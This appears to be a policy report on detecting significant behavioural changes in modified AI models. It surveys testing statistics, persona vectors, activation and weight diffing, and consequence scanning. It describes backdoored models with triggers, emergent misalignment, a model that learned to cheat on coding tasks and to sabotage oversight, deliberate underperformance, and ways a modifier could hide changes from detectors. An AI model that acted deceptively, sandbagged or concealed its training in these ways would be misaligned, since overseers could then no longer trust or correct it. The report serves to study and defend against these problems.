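Here θ is the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the band, and a controls how steeply success falls off outside it. The first σ term is small if the model has too little of the propensity, and the second is small if it has too much. The factor A scales the result so that success is certain in the middle of the band. The tester finds the value of θ that best fits the model's answers to many questions.

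For the gamble above, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale where positive numbers mean avoiding risk. Without special instructions, GPT-4o scored −1.34 and Llama 3.2 scored −2.79. The researchers increase the formula's basic steepness for narrower bands. With a basic steepness of 1, the formula gives GPT-4o a 99% chance of choosing the best option and Llama 3.2 a chance of about 63%.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities in 12 models, with about 250 easy questions for each. The propensities were preferring red or blue, avoiding or seeking risk, being introverted or extraverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They used written instructions to push each model towards one extreme or the other in seven steps. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the instructed and measured levels was at least 0.9. The exceptions included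 GPT-4o and Nvidia's Nemotron, on which instructions about introversion had little effect.

This suggests that the method can measure how far a model's propensity has shifted. However, the researchers changed the models' instructions, not their weights, and none of the four propensities concerns harmful requests. One estimate for o1 also failed completely, at −13.68 ± 393. Someone would still need to develop scales for safety-related propensities and test them on original and fine-tuned models.

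Adding propensities to the demand ratings slightly improved predictions of performance on existing benchmarks. In tests on 12 models, it raised the ranking measure described earlier by 1.9 percentage points for unfamiliar benchmarks, with gains for 10 of the models. It produced no detectable improvement for familiar benchmarks. Exam questions probably make propensities seem less important than they are, and the researchers expect propensities to matter more when models carry out long tasks or interact with people.

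Testers can already make a cruder comparison using safety tests. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour before and after fine-tuning, in effect comparing two simple propensity profiles. Their results depend more on the choice of prompts than an ADeLe score does, because the prompts are not rated for how strongly they encourage misbehaviour. But a sharp rise in harmful answers to the same prompts is good evidence of a significant change, even without a general scale.

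Another expert report for the Joint Research Centre proposes combining capability tests with safety benchmarks for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. It describes these benchmarks as still in development. To limit costs, it recommends the more demanding safety tests only for models that reach a certain level of capability or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This rule would cover a fine-tuned version of a very capable model if the regulator looks at the model's total capability. If the regulator required safety tests only when capability had changed, a model that had only stopped refusing harmful requests would be exempt.

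### Random variation and sample size

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because it usually chooses its words partly at random. Two test runs on an unmodified model will therefore differ slightly, which is one reason Pacchiardi and colleagues say a threshold for the measured difference is necessary. The simplest check is to test the original model twice. If the modified model differs from the original no more than the original's two runs differ from each other, the test has found no evidence of a change.

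The L1 distance is especially prone to this problem because errors in different domains can't cancel out. Suppose each ability score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. The average L1 distance between two runs of the same model would then be about 0.23 over four domains and about 1.0 over all 18 scales. A threshold set without accounting for this error would flag models that hadn't changed.

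Harmful answers are often rare, so testers need many prompts to detect a change in their frequency. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to a proportion p₁ of prompts and the modified model to a proportion p₂. The number of prompts required for each model is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, or a 5% risk of a false alarm if the models are the same. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 1% and 2%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts per model.

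| Harmful answers, original | Harmful answers, modified | Prompts per model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

The rate doubles in every row, but each tenfold drop in the rates requires roughly ten times as many prompts. This is a serious obstacle to measuring the most severe harms, where even one harmful answer in a thousand could matter.

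The formula assumes the answers are independent. A tester who asks 100 questions 23 times each also gets 2,300 answers, but answers to the same question tend to be similar. If their correlation is 0.3, the 2,300 answers contain only about as much information as 300 independent ones. Such a test can still provide strong evidence about those 100 questions, but much weaker evidence about how the model would respond to others.

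Giving both models the same prompts can reduce the number needed, because the tester can then look only at the prompts where the models differ. In the best case, the modified model gives harmful answers to every prompt that the original answered harmfully, and to some others. About 800 shared prompts would then be enough to distinguish a 1% rate of harmful answers from a 2% rate.

Testing for many kinds of harm at once increases the risk of a false alarm. With 20 independent categories and a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, there is a 64% chance that at least one category will appear to have changed when none has. The tester can correct for this by reducing the risk in each category to 0.25%, but distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate then takes about 4,400 prompts per model in every category.

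A small test can miss a real increase in harmful answers. If a company tests its modified model on only 200 prompts and gets no harmful answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. A rule that required a new assessment only after a statistically significant increase would encourage companies to run small tests, because small tests rarely detect an increase. It would be better to require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that any increase is below a set limit. A company whose test was too small to show this would then need a new assessment. The limit would also prevent a test with millions of prompts from triggering a new assessment over a real but trivial increase.

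Training adds another source of randomness. Schreiber and Goldstein's repeated runs showed that the same data and settings can misalign a model with one random seed but not another. A test of one fine-tuned model therefore can't establish that the training recipe is safe, and a company that repeats the training should test the new version too.

### Tracing a fault to the original or the modified model

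The same comparison can help establish who is responsible after something goes wrong. Hacker and Holweg propose running the original and modified models side by side. A fault found only in the modified model would suggest that whoever modified it is responsible.

In the example of the fine-tuned model that falsely accuses a law professor of a crime, an investigator could ask each model about the professor 500 times in varied wording. If the original never makes the accusation and the fine-tuned model makes it 20 times, chance is an implausible explanation for the difference. The original might still make the accusation occasionally, but its true rate is probably below about 0.6%.

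Comparing the two models alone may not be enough, though, because the company may also have added its own instructions or documents. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which merely adding redundant wording to a prompt made the answers much worse. An investigator can separate these influences by testing both models with and without the company's additions. In this invented example, the percentages are the shares of answers that contain the accusation:

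| | Plain prompt | Company's instructions and documents |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 1% |
| Fine-tuned model | 4% | 9% |

Fine-tuning alone adds four percentage points and the company's instructions and documents alone add one, but together they add nine. No calculation can divide the remaining four points neatly between them. That hardly matters if one company is responsible for both, but it would if one company had fine-tuned the model and another had written the instructions. If the original model had also reached 9% with the company's instructions and documents, fine-tuning would not be the cause, although the instructions or documents might be.

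According to Hacker and Holweg, the original provider can still be responsible for a fault that appears only in a particular context if, for example, the provider failed to give adequate instructions or to warn customers about limitations it knew of.

To make such comparisons easier, they want both parties to test in advance. The original provider would test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results. The company that customises it would test the new version in its intended setting, with measures suited to that setting. This division of work is sensible, but the company's tests could miss harmful abilities outside that setting. A company that sells a laboratory assistant might carefully check its answers about routine experiments and never test whether it now helps people make poisons. The company should therefore also repeat the provider's safety tests on the modified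 model.

### Missing thresholds and untested conditions

There is no agreed threshold for how much a model's behaviour must change before the modification counts as significant. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, and say it would help them to have data on how many modified models each possible threshold would catch. According to the Joint Research Centre (2025), its expert pool's work informed the Commission's guidelines, but the guidelines base their criterion for modifications on compute and include no behavioural threshold.

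Researchers could begin to fill this gap by measuring three groups of models in the same way: unmodified models tested twice, models with routine and apparently harmless fine-tuning, and models deliberately made more dangerous. A useful threshold would separate the third group from the other two. Capability distance probably has no such threshold, because removing a model's refusals can leave its abilities intact. Safety tests are more promising, but the threshold would have to be much lower for an increase in help with weapons than for an increase in rudeness.

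No threshold can detect behaviour that the tests never bring out. The models with conditional misalignment, for example, could pass the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues. Adding more ordinary prompts is an inefficient way to find such behaviour. If the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts, a random sample of 2,300 has only a 2.3% chance of including it.

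The Joint Research Centre's companion study recommends using the same settings and tools for every model, so that the results are comparable. It also recommends rewording some questions and varying their format, which could expose behaviour that depends on small details. But a model may act differently with tools that the testers didn't provide, and rewording is unlikely to produce a secret phrase that someone chose as a trigger. The study also warns that models may have seen the test questions during training and that developers might deliberately make them underperform.

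Testers are more likely to detect a modification if their prompts resemble the data used to make it. Dubiński and colleagues exposed hidden misalignment this way, but they had created the training data themselves. An outside tester would first have to find out what the modifier's data contained.

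## Predicting behavioural change from training records and model internals

Thoroughly testing a model and its modified version can take thousands of prompts and still miss behaviour that depends on an unusual cue. A regulator could instead infer how the model's behaviour changed from evidence such as the modifier's training records, the training data, or the numbers inside the two models. This usually takes less work than full testing, and it can help regulators choose which modified models to test and help testers decide what to look for.

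### Proxy metrics

A proxy metric is a quantity, such as the compute used for a modification, that is used to predict how much the modification will change a model's behaviour. Pacchiardi and colleagues also list the modification's financial cost, the amount and variety of the data, and the strength of the alteration. A regulator could use absolute figures or compare them with the original model's size or training cost.

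| Technique | Cost and compute | Amount and variety of data | Measures of strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Size of the update, number of weights changed |
| Distillation | Yes | Yes | The same, plus features of the teacher model |
| Unlearning | Yes | Yes | Strength of the unlearning |
| Pruning | Yes | Depends on the method | Strength of the pruning |
| Quantisation | No | No | Strength of the quantisation |

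Pacchiardi and colleagues write elsewhere in the study that compute applies to all five techniques, but their table excludes quantisation, and the table seems right. They suggest measuring the variety of data with word statistics or with the demand scales that testers use for capability profiles. A million near-identical customer complaints would then score much lower for variety than a million questions of every kind and difficulty.

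Different training methods can change a model in different ways with the same amount of compute, so a regulator would have to study each method separately. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this manageable because they believe that most modified models are produced by a few methods, and they name LoRA fine-tuning, distillation and quantisation.

Adding a skill to a model is much harder than removing one. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't explain why, but the likely reason is that a skill depends on many weights working together, so almost any large disturbance will break it, while very few changes will create a new one. The same amount of compute could therefore remove an ability completely or add very little. Modifications that use little compute still matter, because refusing dangerous requests is also something a model has learned, and a modifier can remove it with little compute.

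### Linking a proxy to behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose a protocol for finding out whether a proxy predicts behavioural change. For each method of modification, researchers would take five steps:

1. Choose the metrics that describe the modification.
2. Design experiments that vary those metrics systematically.
3. Apply the experiments to a set of models.
4. Measure how far each model's capability profile moves.
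5. If the metrics predict that movement well enough, convert the threshold for capability profiles into a threshold for the metrics.

Their example is quantisation. Researchers would reduce three older language models, GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, to 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight, using rounding schemes that are either symmetric or asymmetric around zero. Testing every combination would produce 18 modified models to compare with their originals.

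Suppose the regulator treats an L1 distance of 1.0 between capability profiles as significant, and the distances are about 0.2 at 8 bits, 0.5 at 6 bits and 1.4 at 4 bits for all three models. The regulator could then require a closer look at any model reduced to 4 bits, without first testing each one. But if the distance for LLaMA-7B were only 0.4 at 4 bits, the number of bits alone would be a poor predictor, and the rule would also have to depend on the model's size or design. Researchers should check the rule on models they didn't use to derive it. They should also use models more capable than GPT-2, which probably fails so many of the questions that its scores have little room to fall.

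The study contains no results from this protocol. Researchers have since run experiments with a similar structure, but measured outcomes other than capability profiles. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples and varied the share that contained bad answers. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the examples contained subtly wrong health advice, or once 75% contained insecure code. The amount of data and the training method were the same, so a threshold based on the share of bad data would need a different value for each subject. The protocol would also miss this kind of change if researchers measured only capabilities in the fourth step.

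### Reading the training data with persona vectors

An examiner who has the training data can study its content as well as its amount. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which can help predict how a dataset will change a model's character. The method uses activations, the numbers a network calculates at each layer as it processes text. A trait such as flattery corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of these numbers.

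Finding the direction requires only a description of the trait in ordinary language. An automated procedure collects answers in which the model displays the trait and answers in which it doesn't. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains, the persona vector is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

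To judge a dataset before training, a developer runs the original model on the training answers and on its own answers to the same prompts, then measures how far each set of activations points along v, the vector for a trait such as flattery. If the model's own answers average 0.5 on the flattery vector and the training answers average 2.5, training will probably make the model more flattering. If both average 2.5, the prompts already lead the model to flatter, and the dataset adds little. The same calculation can pick out individual examples for a person to check.

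Persona vectors seem to keep working after further training, which makes it easier to compare a modified model with its original. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that vectors extracted from early versions of a model could still strengthen the same traits after the model was later trained as an assistant. A developer might therefore be able to extract the vectors once and reuse them for later versions.

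But a vector named after a trait doesn't always measure it well. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reused Chen's vectors on models fine-tuned to give advice. When the flattery vector was used to distinguish an answer that mainly challenged the user from one that didn't challenge the user at all, it was right only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An examiner should therefore check each vector against graded answers from the model being examined. Persona vectors also cover only traits that someone has thought to describe.

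### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Subliminal learning is the hardest case for anyone who inspects training data. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model can pass on a trait through data that appears unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats and then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and separators, and fine-tune a student model on 10,000 of the rest. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often chooses cats, although its fine-tuning data included neither the teacher's instructions nor the word "cat".

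Nobody reading those lists would notice a preference for cats, and a filter for harmful content wouldn't help. Researchers have also transferred backdoors this way, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a secret trigger.

Researchers disagree about how often this would happen in practice. Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. They found that it disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and that it depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one experiment, a Qwen model picked up a preference for wolves from a teacher model, using training examples that all began with a system prompt naming it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers with that prompt but in only 13.0% with no system prompt, not much above the original model's 8.9%.

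The same experiment shows why a regulator should not assume that training more parameters always changes behaviour more. The rank of a LoRA adapter is the width of its thin matrices, so a higher rank means more trainable parameters. With the ChatGPT prompt, the share of answers mentioning wolves was 61.0% at rank 2, 97.9% at rank 8 and 17.9% at rank 256.

The experiments in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) produced the effect without LoRA. They also produced it between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, although earlier work had suggested that teacher and student must start from the same weights. They used base models, which have had no training as chat assistants, so they don't show that the effect is common in ordinary chatbots. Even if Nief and colleagues are right about LoRA, that is only slightly reassuring, because LoRA is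 one of the most popular ways to fine-tune a model.

According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), shuffling the numbers within the answers or paraphrasing the data destroys the hidden signal. A careful developer could do either before training as a precaution, but someone who wanted to pass on a trait secretly would not. Training records should therefore state which model generated any synthetic data and what instructions it had, because the data may not reveal either.

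### Comparing activations

The trait may still be visible inside the student. Minder, Dumas and colleagues show how to look for such traces in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). Their method requires the original and fine-tuned models but no training data. They run both models on 10,000 passages of ordinary text, record the activations in the middle layer for the first five tokens, and calculate the average difference at each position:

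δⱼ = average of (fine-tuned activation at token j − original activation at token j)

The difference δⱼ is a long list of numbers. To interpret it, the researchers use a tool that finds the words it most resembles. For a model trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for cats, these words included "cat" and "kitty". The researchers also add an enlarged copy of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers unrelated prompts. When they did this to a model trained on risky financial advice and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead.

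Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a game, and one had been trained to favour cats. GPT-5 acted as the investigator and tried to work out what each model had learned. Another model graded GPT-5's conclusions from 1 to 5, where 2 meant GPT-5 had identified the broad subject of the training.

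| What the investigator had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation results and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The investigator identified the love of cats without sending further prompts. The results also held when the researchers compared some of the fine-tuned chat models with the base models they were originally built from. This would help an examiner who doesn't know exactly which version a company modified.

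Someone who knows what a model was trained on may still not know whether it has become dangerous. Wang and colleagues looked for internal signs of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features (2.1 million in this case), only a few of which are active at once. They measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers, shortlisted 1,000, and artificially strengthened each one to see whether the model misbehaved.

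The most influential feature normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but the researchers had found the feature using some of the same models, so this overstates how well it would classify new ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant.

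The toxic persona feature can also give early warning. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. This could be a false alarm, since a more active feature does no harm by itself. However, Wang and colleagues also found the feature more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. That model also scored 0% on the misalignment test, but other tests found that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, so in that case at least, the feature pointed to a real problem that the misalignment test had missed.

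Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and studied models after brief fine-tuning. When they ranked the features using only the training data, the toxic persona feature was still among the top 100, but someone would have had to interpret those features one by one to work out which mattered.

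### Comparing weights

An examiner can also compare the weights directly. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that this avoids a weakness of activation-based methods, which can reveal a behaviour only if the examiner's text elicits it. Ordinary text is unlikely to contain a backdoor's trigger, but the training that created the backdoor changed the weights.

For each weight matrix, Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the original from the modified version and break the difference down into separate directions, ordered by size:

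ΔW = W(modified) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here u is a direction in the layer's output, v is a direction in its input, and σ is the size of the change along them. For each layer, the researchers keep the 20 output directions with the largest changes from each of two matrices, 40 in total. They then run the modified model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest alignment of its activations with each direction. If a new prompt produces an alignment outside the recorded range for any direction, the monitor flags the prompt and widens the range.

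False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more prompts. If all prompts come from the same mix of ordinary traffic, the newest of n prompts has a 1/n chance of being the highest so far in a given direction and a 1/n chance of being the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so after 256,000 ordinary prompts the false alarm rate is at most about 1%. In the backdoor experiments, the measured rates were all below 1%.

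Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored models, which complied with harmful requests when a prompt contained the trigger. In seven, the monitor flagged more than 99% of the triggered conversations the first time they appeared. They report a range of 93% to 100% for all nine, but their results include one model at 67%. They think its rate was lower because its trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", also occurred in the ordinary conversations. The monitor did much better in a rerun with different triggers. One kind consisted of five models that other researchers had backdoored during reinforcement learning. The monitor flagged at least 98.7% of triggered prompts on each of these five, while a rival method that uses only the model's outputs caught between 0.3% and 32% at a 2% false alarm rate.

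The monitor was less consistent with models that had undergone unlearning. It flagged 91% of the conversations about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, but only 36% of those about hazardous biology and hacking in a model trained to forget those subjects. Suppressing some of the directions in the second model restored 77% of its original performance on a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, so the unlearning had evidently hidden much of the knowledge without deleting it. A regulator shouldn't accept unlearning as a reduction in risk without checking whether the knowledge can be recovered, at least if people can download the weights.

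### What access each method needs

Much of this evidence is available only to someone who holds the weights.

| Evidence | What the examiner needs |
|---|---|
| Proxy metrics | The modifier's training records |
| Persona vectors applied to data | The training data and the original model's weights |
| Activation differences and persona features | The weights of both models |
| Weight differences | The weights of both models, and ordinary conversations for monitoring |
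| Differences in token probabilities | Both models' probabilities or scores for possible next tokens |
| Differences in written answers | Ordinary use of both models |

If a company fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's online service, usually only the developer can inspect the weights. If the original model is open-weight, anyone can obtain its weights, but the modifier may keep the modified weights private, so outsiders can't compare the two. When Zhong and Raghunathan tried their method on the modified weights alone, detection ranged from perfect for some models to little better than chance for others.

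Newer methods reduce the need for weights. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) uses only the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token. By default, it runs both models on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens whose scores fine-tuning has raised most, and counts which tokens appear in the most lists. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even if it almost never produces the word.

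Kocher and colleagues tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had given 52 unusual habits and then trained to hide them. One was a belief that recipes should include chocolate, even when it makes no sense. The most frequent tokens included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the 52 habits. Spanish or multilingual text revealed another habit, about naming colours in Spanish answers, so the results depend on the choice of text. Testers who see a word such as "chocolate" learn only where to look, and they still have to find out what the model does.

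The method in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (2026) also works from token probabilities and can recover exact names and numbers from the false facts a model has learned. But online services often give customers probabilities for only a few tokens, or none. To use these methods, a regulator would probably have to require fuller access.

### From narrow fine-tunes to ordinary ones

Most of these experiments used models fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, which makes the traces unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues think such models overfit. If every training example is about cake, a model can improve its predictions by keeping a slight bias toward cake, even when the text is about something else. When the researchers removed the activation difference, the three models predicted the fine-tuning data less well, and two of them predicted ordinary text better.

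Mixing unrelated text into the training data removes much of the trace. Minder and colleagues started with 40,000 documents containing false facts, and adding only 4,000 ordinary texts weakened the trace considerably. With 40,000 ordinary texts, the investigator no longer averaged a grade above 2. The models generally still learned the false facts, although one small Llama model learned them less well. A modifier could therefore hide a change with little loss of its effect. The extra text would also make the modification look larger to a regulator who measured only compute.

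Kocher and colleagues' method outperformed activation differences at every mixture of ordinary text and fine-tuning data they tried, up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. These mixtures are still much simpler than a commercial update that combines many subjects and goals. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of ordinary chat training with their method, and only partial traces in models adapted to a professional field. A typical business fine-tune, such as a model for insurance claims, is probably closest to these professional models.

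The weight comparison has had some success with ordinary models. Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the chat versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama, using a million conversations for each. They found 26 directions related to emoji in Qwen but only one or two in each of the others. In a separate test of 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But the method found no political directions in OLMo, although 1.7% to 3.7% of the training data samples they checked were political. They suggest that this data may not have changed the model's behaviour, in which case the training records would be misleading. The method could also have missed a change.

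Other methods have missed changes that researchers knew were there. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two ways of finding differences between models. Both detected harmful advice in a misaligned Qwen model and found undocumented differences between two releases of Google's Gemini. But neither detected that a fine-tuned Gemma model had learned to assume its user was a woman. They found instead that its answers were shorter and less detailed, which were real side effects of the training but not its purpose. Kocher and colleagues also describe an exercise in which auditors had to distinguish models that deliberately underperformed from harmless ones, and classified only one of five correctly.

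A regulator can therefore give considerable weight to a clear internal trace of something dangerous, and use it to direct further tests. Finding no trace is much weaker evidence that a model is safe, especially after broad training or when the modifier had a reason to hide the change. That result shouldn't exempt a capable model from safety tests.

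## Consequence scanning and failure analysis

The people who modify a model usually know things that test results and weight comparisons don't show, such as where the training data came from, what they left out and who will use the model. A company can ask them what the modification could cause, whom it could affect and how bad the effects could be. This takes no statistics, and a team can do it before training starts. For example, a team that plans to fine-tune a chatbot on posts from a hate forum can see what could go wrong without running thousands of test prompts.

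Hacker and Holweg recommend doing this with two existing methods, consequence scanning and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA).

### Where the methods come from

Consequence scanning comes from Doteveryone, a British think tank that promoted responsible technology. Its 2019 toolkit, *Consequence Scanning*, describes a workshop for teams that build digital products. The team discusses a product's intended and unintended consequences, which positive ones to focus on, and which ones to mitigate. It records the answers and assigns specific people to act on them.

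Doteveryone's *Consequence Scanning Recommended Structure* divides a session into two phases. Participants first write down consequences in silence, group similar ones and add more after reading what the others wrote. They then sort the consequences into those they can act on, those they can influence and those they should monitor, and vote on which matter most.

mySociety, a British charity that adopted the method, points out that intended consequences can also be harmful. For example, an energy supplier may want its chatbot to end conversations quickly, which is bad for a customer who needs time to explain a problem.

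FMEA could easily overlook that harm, because nothing has failed. It comes from engineering, where aerospace and car manufacturers use it widely, and hospitals have used it since the early 1990s. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, describe five steps:

1. Choose a process, usually a risky one.
2. Assemble a team with different kinds of expertise.
3. Map the process and list the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects.
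4. Score each failure for severity, probability and detectability, usually out of 10, and multiply the three scores.
5. Recommend ways to reduce the risk.

The product in the fourth step is the risk priority number:

Risk priority number = severity × probability × detectability

A high detectability score means a failure is hard to detect. On the scale in *Quality risk management for microbial control in membrane-based water for injection production*, a score of 1 means existing methods can identify a hazard precisely, and 8 means there is almost no effective direct way to find it.

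### What Hacker and Holweg leave open

Hacker and Holweg take the three factors from FMEA and use consequence scanning to examine the effects on everyone involved. They describe scanning as part of the FMEA toolkit and don't mention Doteveryone, whose workshop involves no scoring. They also want the scan to be "technically informed", while Doteveryone tells teams they need little preparation or expertise. Hacker and Holweg's requirement seems right for fine-tuning, since a team without technical knowledge may not realise that a small dataset can weaken a model's refusals.

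They don't give a scoring scale or a general definition of the "major risks" that a scan should find, and their hypothetical examples only partly clarify the term. Retrieving documents from an ordinary company archive typically raises no major risk, but retrieving them from a nuclear oversight agency probably does. A custom chatbot that impersonates doctors or lawyers without safeguards might also raise one.

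The maintenance assistant with outdated manuals is harder to classify. Hacker and Holweg accept that its errors could kill workers, but they wouldn't treat the company as a model provider, because the fault lies in the choice of documents rather than the model and the company would already be liable under tort law. They would make an exception only for catastrophic risks. Yet they regard fine-tuning that leads a model to falsely accuse a law professor as substantial, at least for ordinary risk. Severity alone therefore doesn't determine what counts as major, and two careful companies could reach different conclusions about the same modification.

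### A worked scan

Suppose an energy supplier fine-tunes an open-weight model on 50,000 customer-service chats, using far less compute than the one-third criterion requires. The supplier's staff have always moved distressed customers to a telephone line, so the chats include almost no conversations about anxiety, grief or suicide. This example adapts one of Hacker and Holweg's cases, in which a company trains a chatbot with human feedback but omits psychological warning signs, and the chatbot occasionally gives harmful advice about suicide.

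The company brings together the engineer who prepared the data, two customer-service agents, a member of the debt team and an outside mental health specialist. The agents matter most at the start because they know about the telephone line, while the engineer may have seen only 50,000 tidy conversations about bills.

The team lists four possible failures and scores them before considering any new safeguards. All the scores are invented for this example.

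| What the model might do | People affected | Severity | Likelihood | Detectability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage a suicidal customer to self-harm | Customer and family | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Ignore a mention of suicide and continue about the bill | Customer and family | 9 | 4 | 8 | 288 |
| Press a desperate customer to accept unaffordable repayments | Customer and household | 7 | 4 | 6 | 168 |
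| Send a cheerful sales message to a bereaved customer | Bereaved customer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 125 |

The most serious failures get high detectability scores, meaning they are hard to detect, because a harmed customer may never complain, and a chat in which the model ignored a warning looks much like any other chat about a bill.

The likelihood scores are little more than guesses. Leaving examples of distress out of the new data doesn't erase what the original model learned about it, so the modified model may still offer a distressed customer a crisis line. But 50,000 examples that are all about billing could also teach it to keep discussing billing whatever the customer writes. The team can't settle this by discussion, so it records what evidence would change its view.

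| Failure | Safeguard | Evidence that would change the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging self-harm | A separate filter blocks the reply and alerts trained staff | Even one such reply in testing would raise the likelihood score |
| Ignoring a mention of suicide | Good responses added to the training data, and a transfer to trained staff | If the modified model offers help as often as the original, fine-tuning probably hasn't increased this risk |
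| Unaffordable repayments | Staff approve every repayment plan | A high rate of missed payments would raise the score |
| Sales message after a death | No sales messages once a customer mentions a death | Few problems in a sample of real chats would lower the score |

The safeguards need testing too. A filter that searches for the word "suicide" would miss a customer who writes, "You won't have to worry about my account much longer." The agents and the specialist can suggest indirect messages like this for the tests.

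Suppose the company then tests the modified model on 3,000 varied messages from imaginary suicidal customers, and the model never encourages self-harm. The true rate of such replies is probably below 0.1%. If 500 customers a year mention suicide, even a rate of 0.1% would mean one such reply every two years on average. The company would still need the filter, but the test would be a much better basis for judging the risk than the team's original guess.

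Until the company has such results, the scan should count as having found a major risk. Hacker and Holweg also consider this kind of modification typically substantial.

### Why multiplying the scores can mislead

In the first table, encouraging a customer to self-harm has the lowest product, 10 × 1 × 10 = 100. The tactless sales message scores 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, so a company that worked from the highest product to the lowest would deal with it before the encouragement of self-harm.

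Shebl and colleagues explain that the scores are only rankings, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. The effect of raising one score also depends on the other two. A failure scored 3 for severity, 8 for probability and 8 for detectability and another scored 8, 3 and 8 both have a product of 192. Raising the severity by one point adds 64 to the first product but only 24 to the second, although the second failure was already much more severe.

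A fixed cut-off makes this worse. In *Real-time gated proton therapy*, Koh, Tan and colleagues (2025) note that several cancer treatment studies have used a product of 125 as the threshold for acceptable risk, and that one study called this number arbitrary. Under such a rule, the energy supplier could leave the risk of encouraging self-harm unaddressed.

Similar results can appear in ordinary FMEA worksheets. A sample published by VMIA, an Australian public insurer, covers a nurse entering the wrong dose into a drug pump. Severity is 10, probability 1 and detectability 3, so the product is 30 and the recommended action is "None". The pump's software blocks doses outside a set range, which may justify the low score, but a wrong dose within that range would presumably still reach the patient.

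For modified models, it would be safer to consider severity first. Any failure that scores 9 or 10 for severity should lead to a test or a safeguard, regardless of the product of its scores. The team could still use these products to decide which less severe failures to address first.

### When scorers disagree

Even without the multiplication, a scan's results depend on who takes part. Westgard QC's *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* describes two teams from the same English hospital trust that separately analysed the use of two antibiotics. Each team found about 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists, so each missed about 40% of the roughly 83 failures found in total. The products for all the failures added up to 1,165 for one team and 4,518 for the other, and the teams disagreed about the five most important failures.

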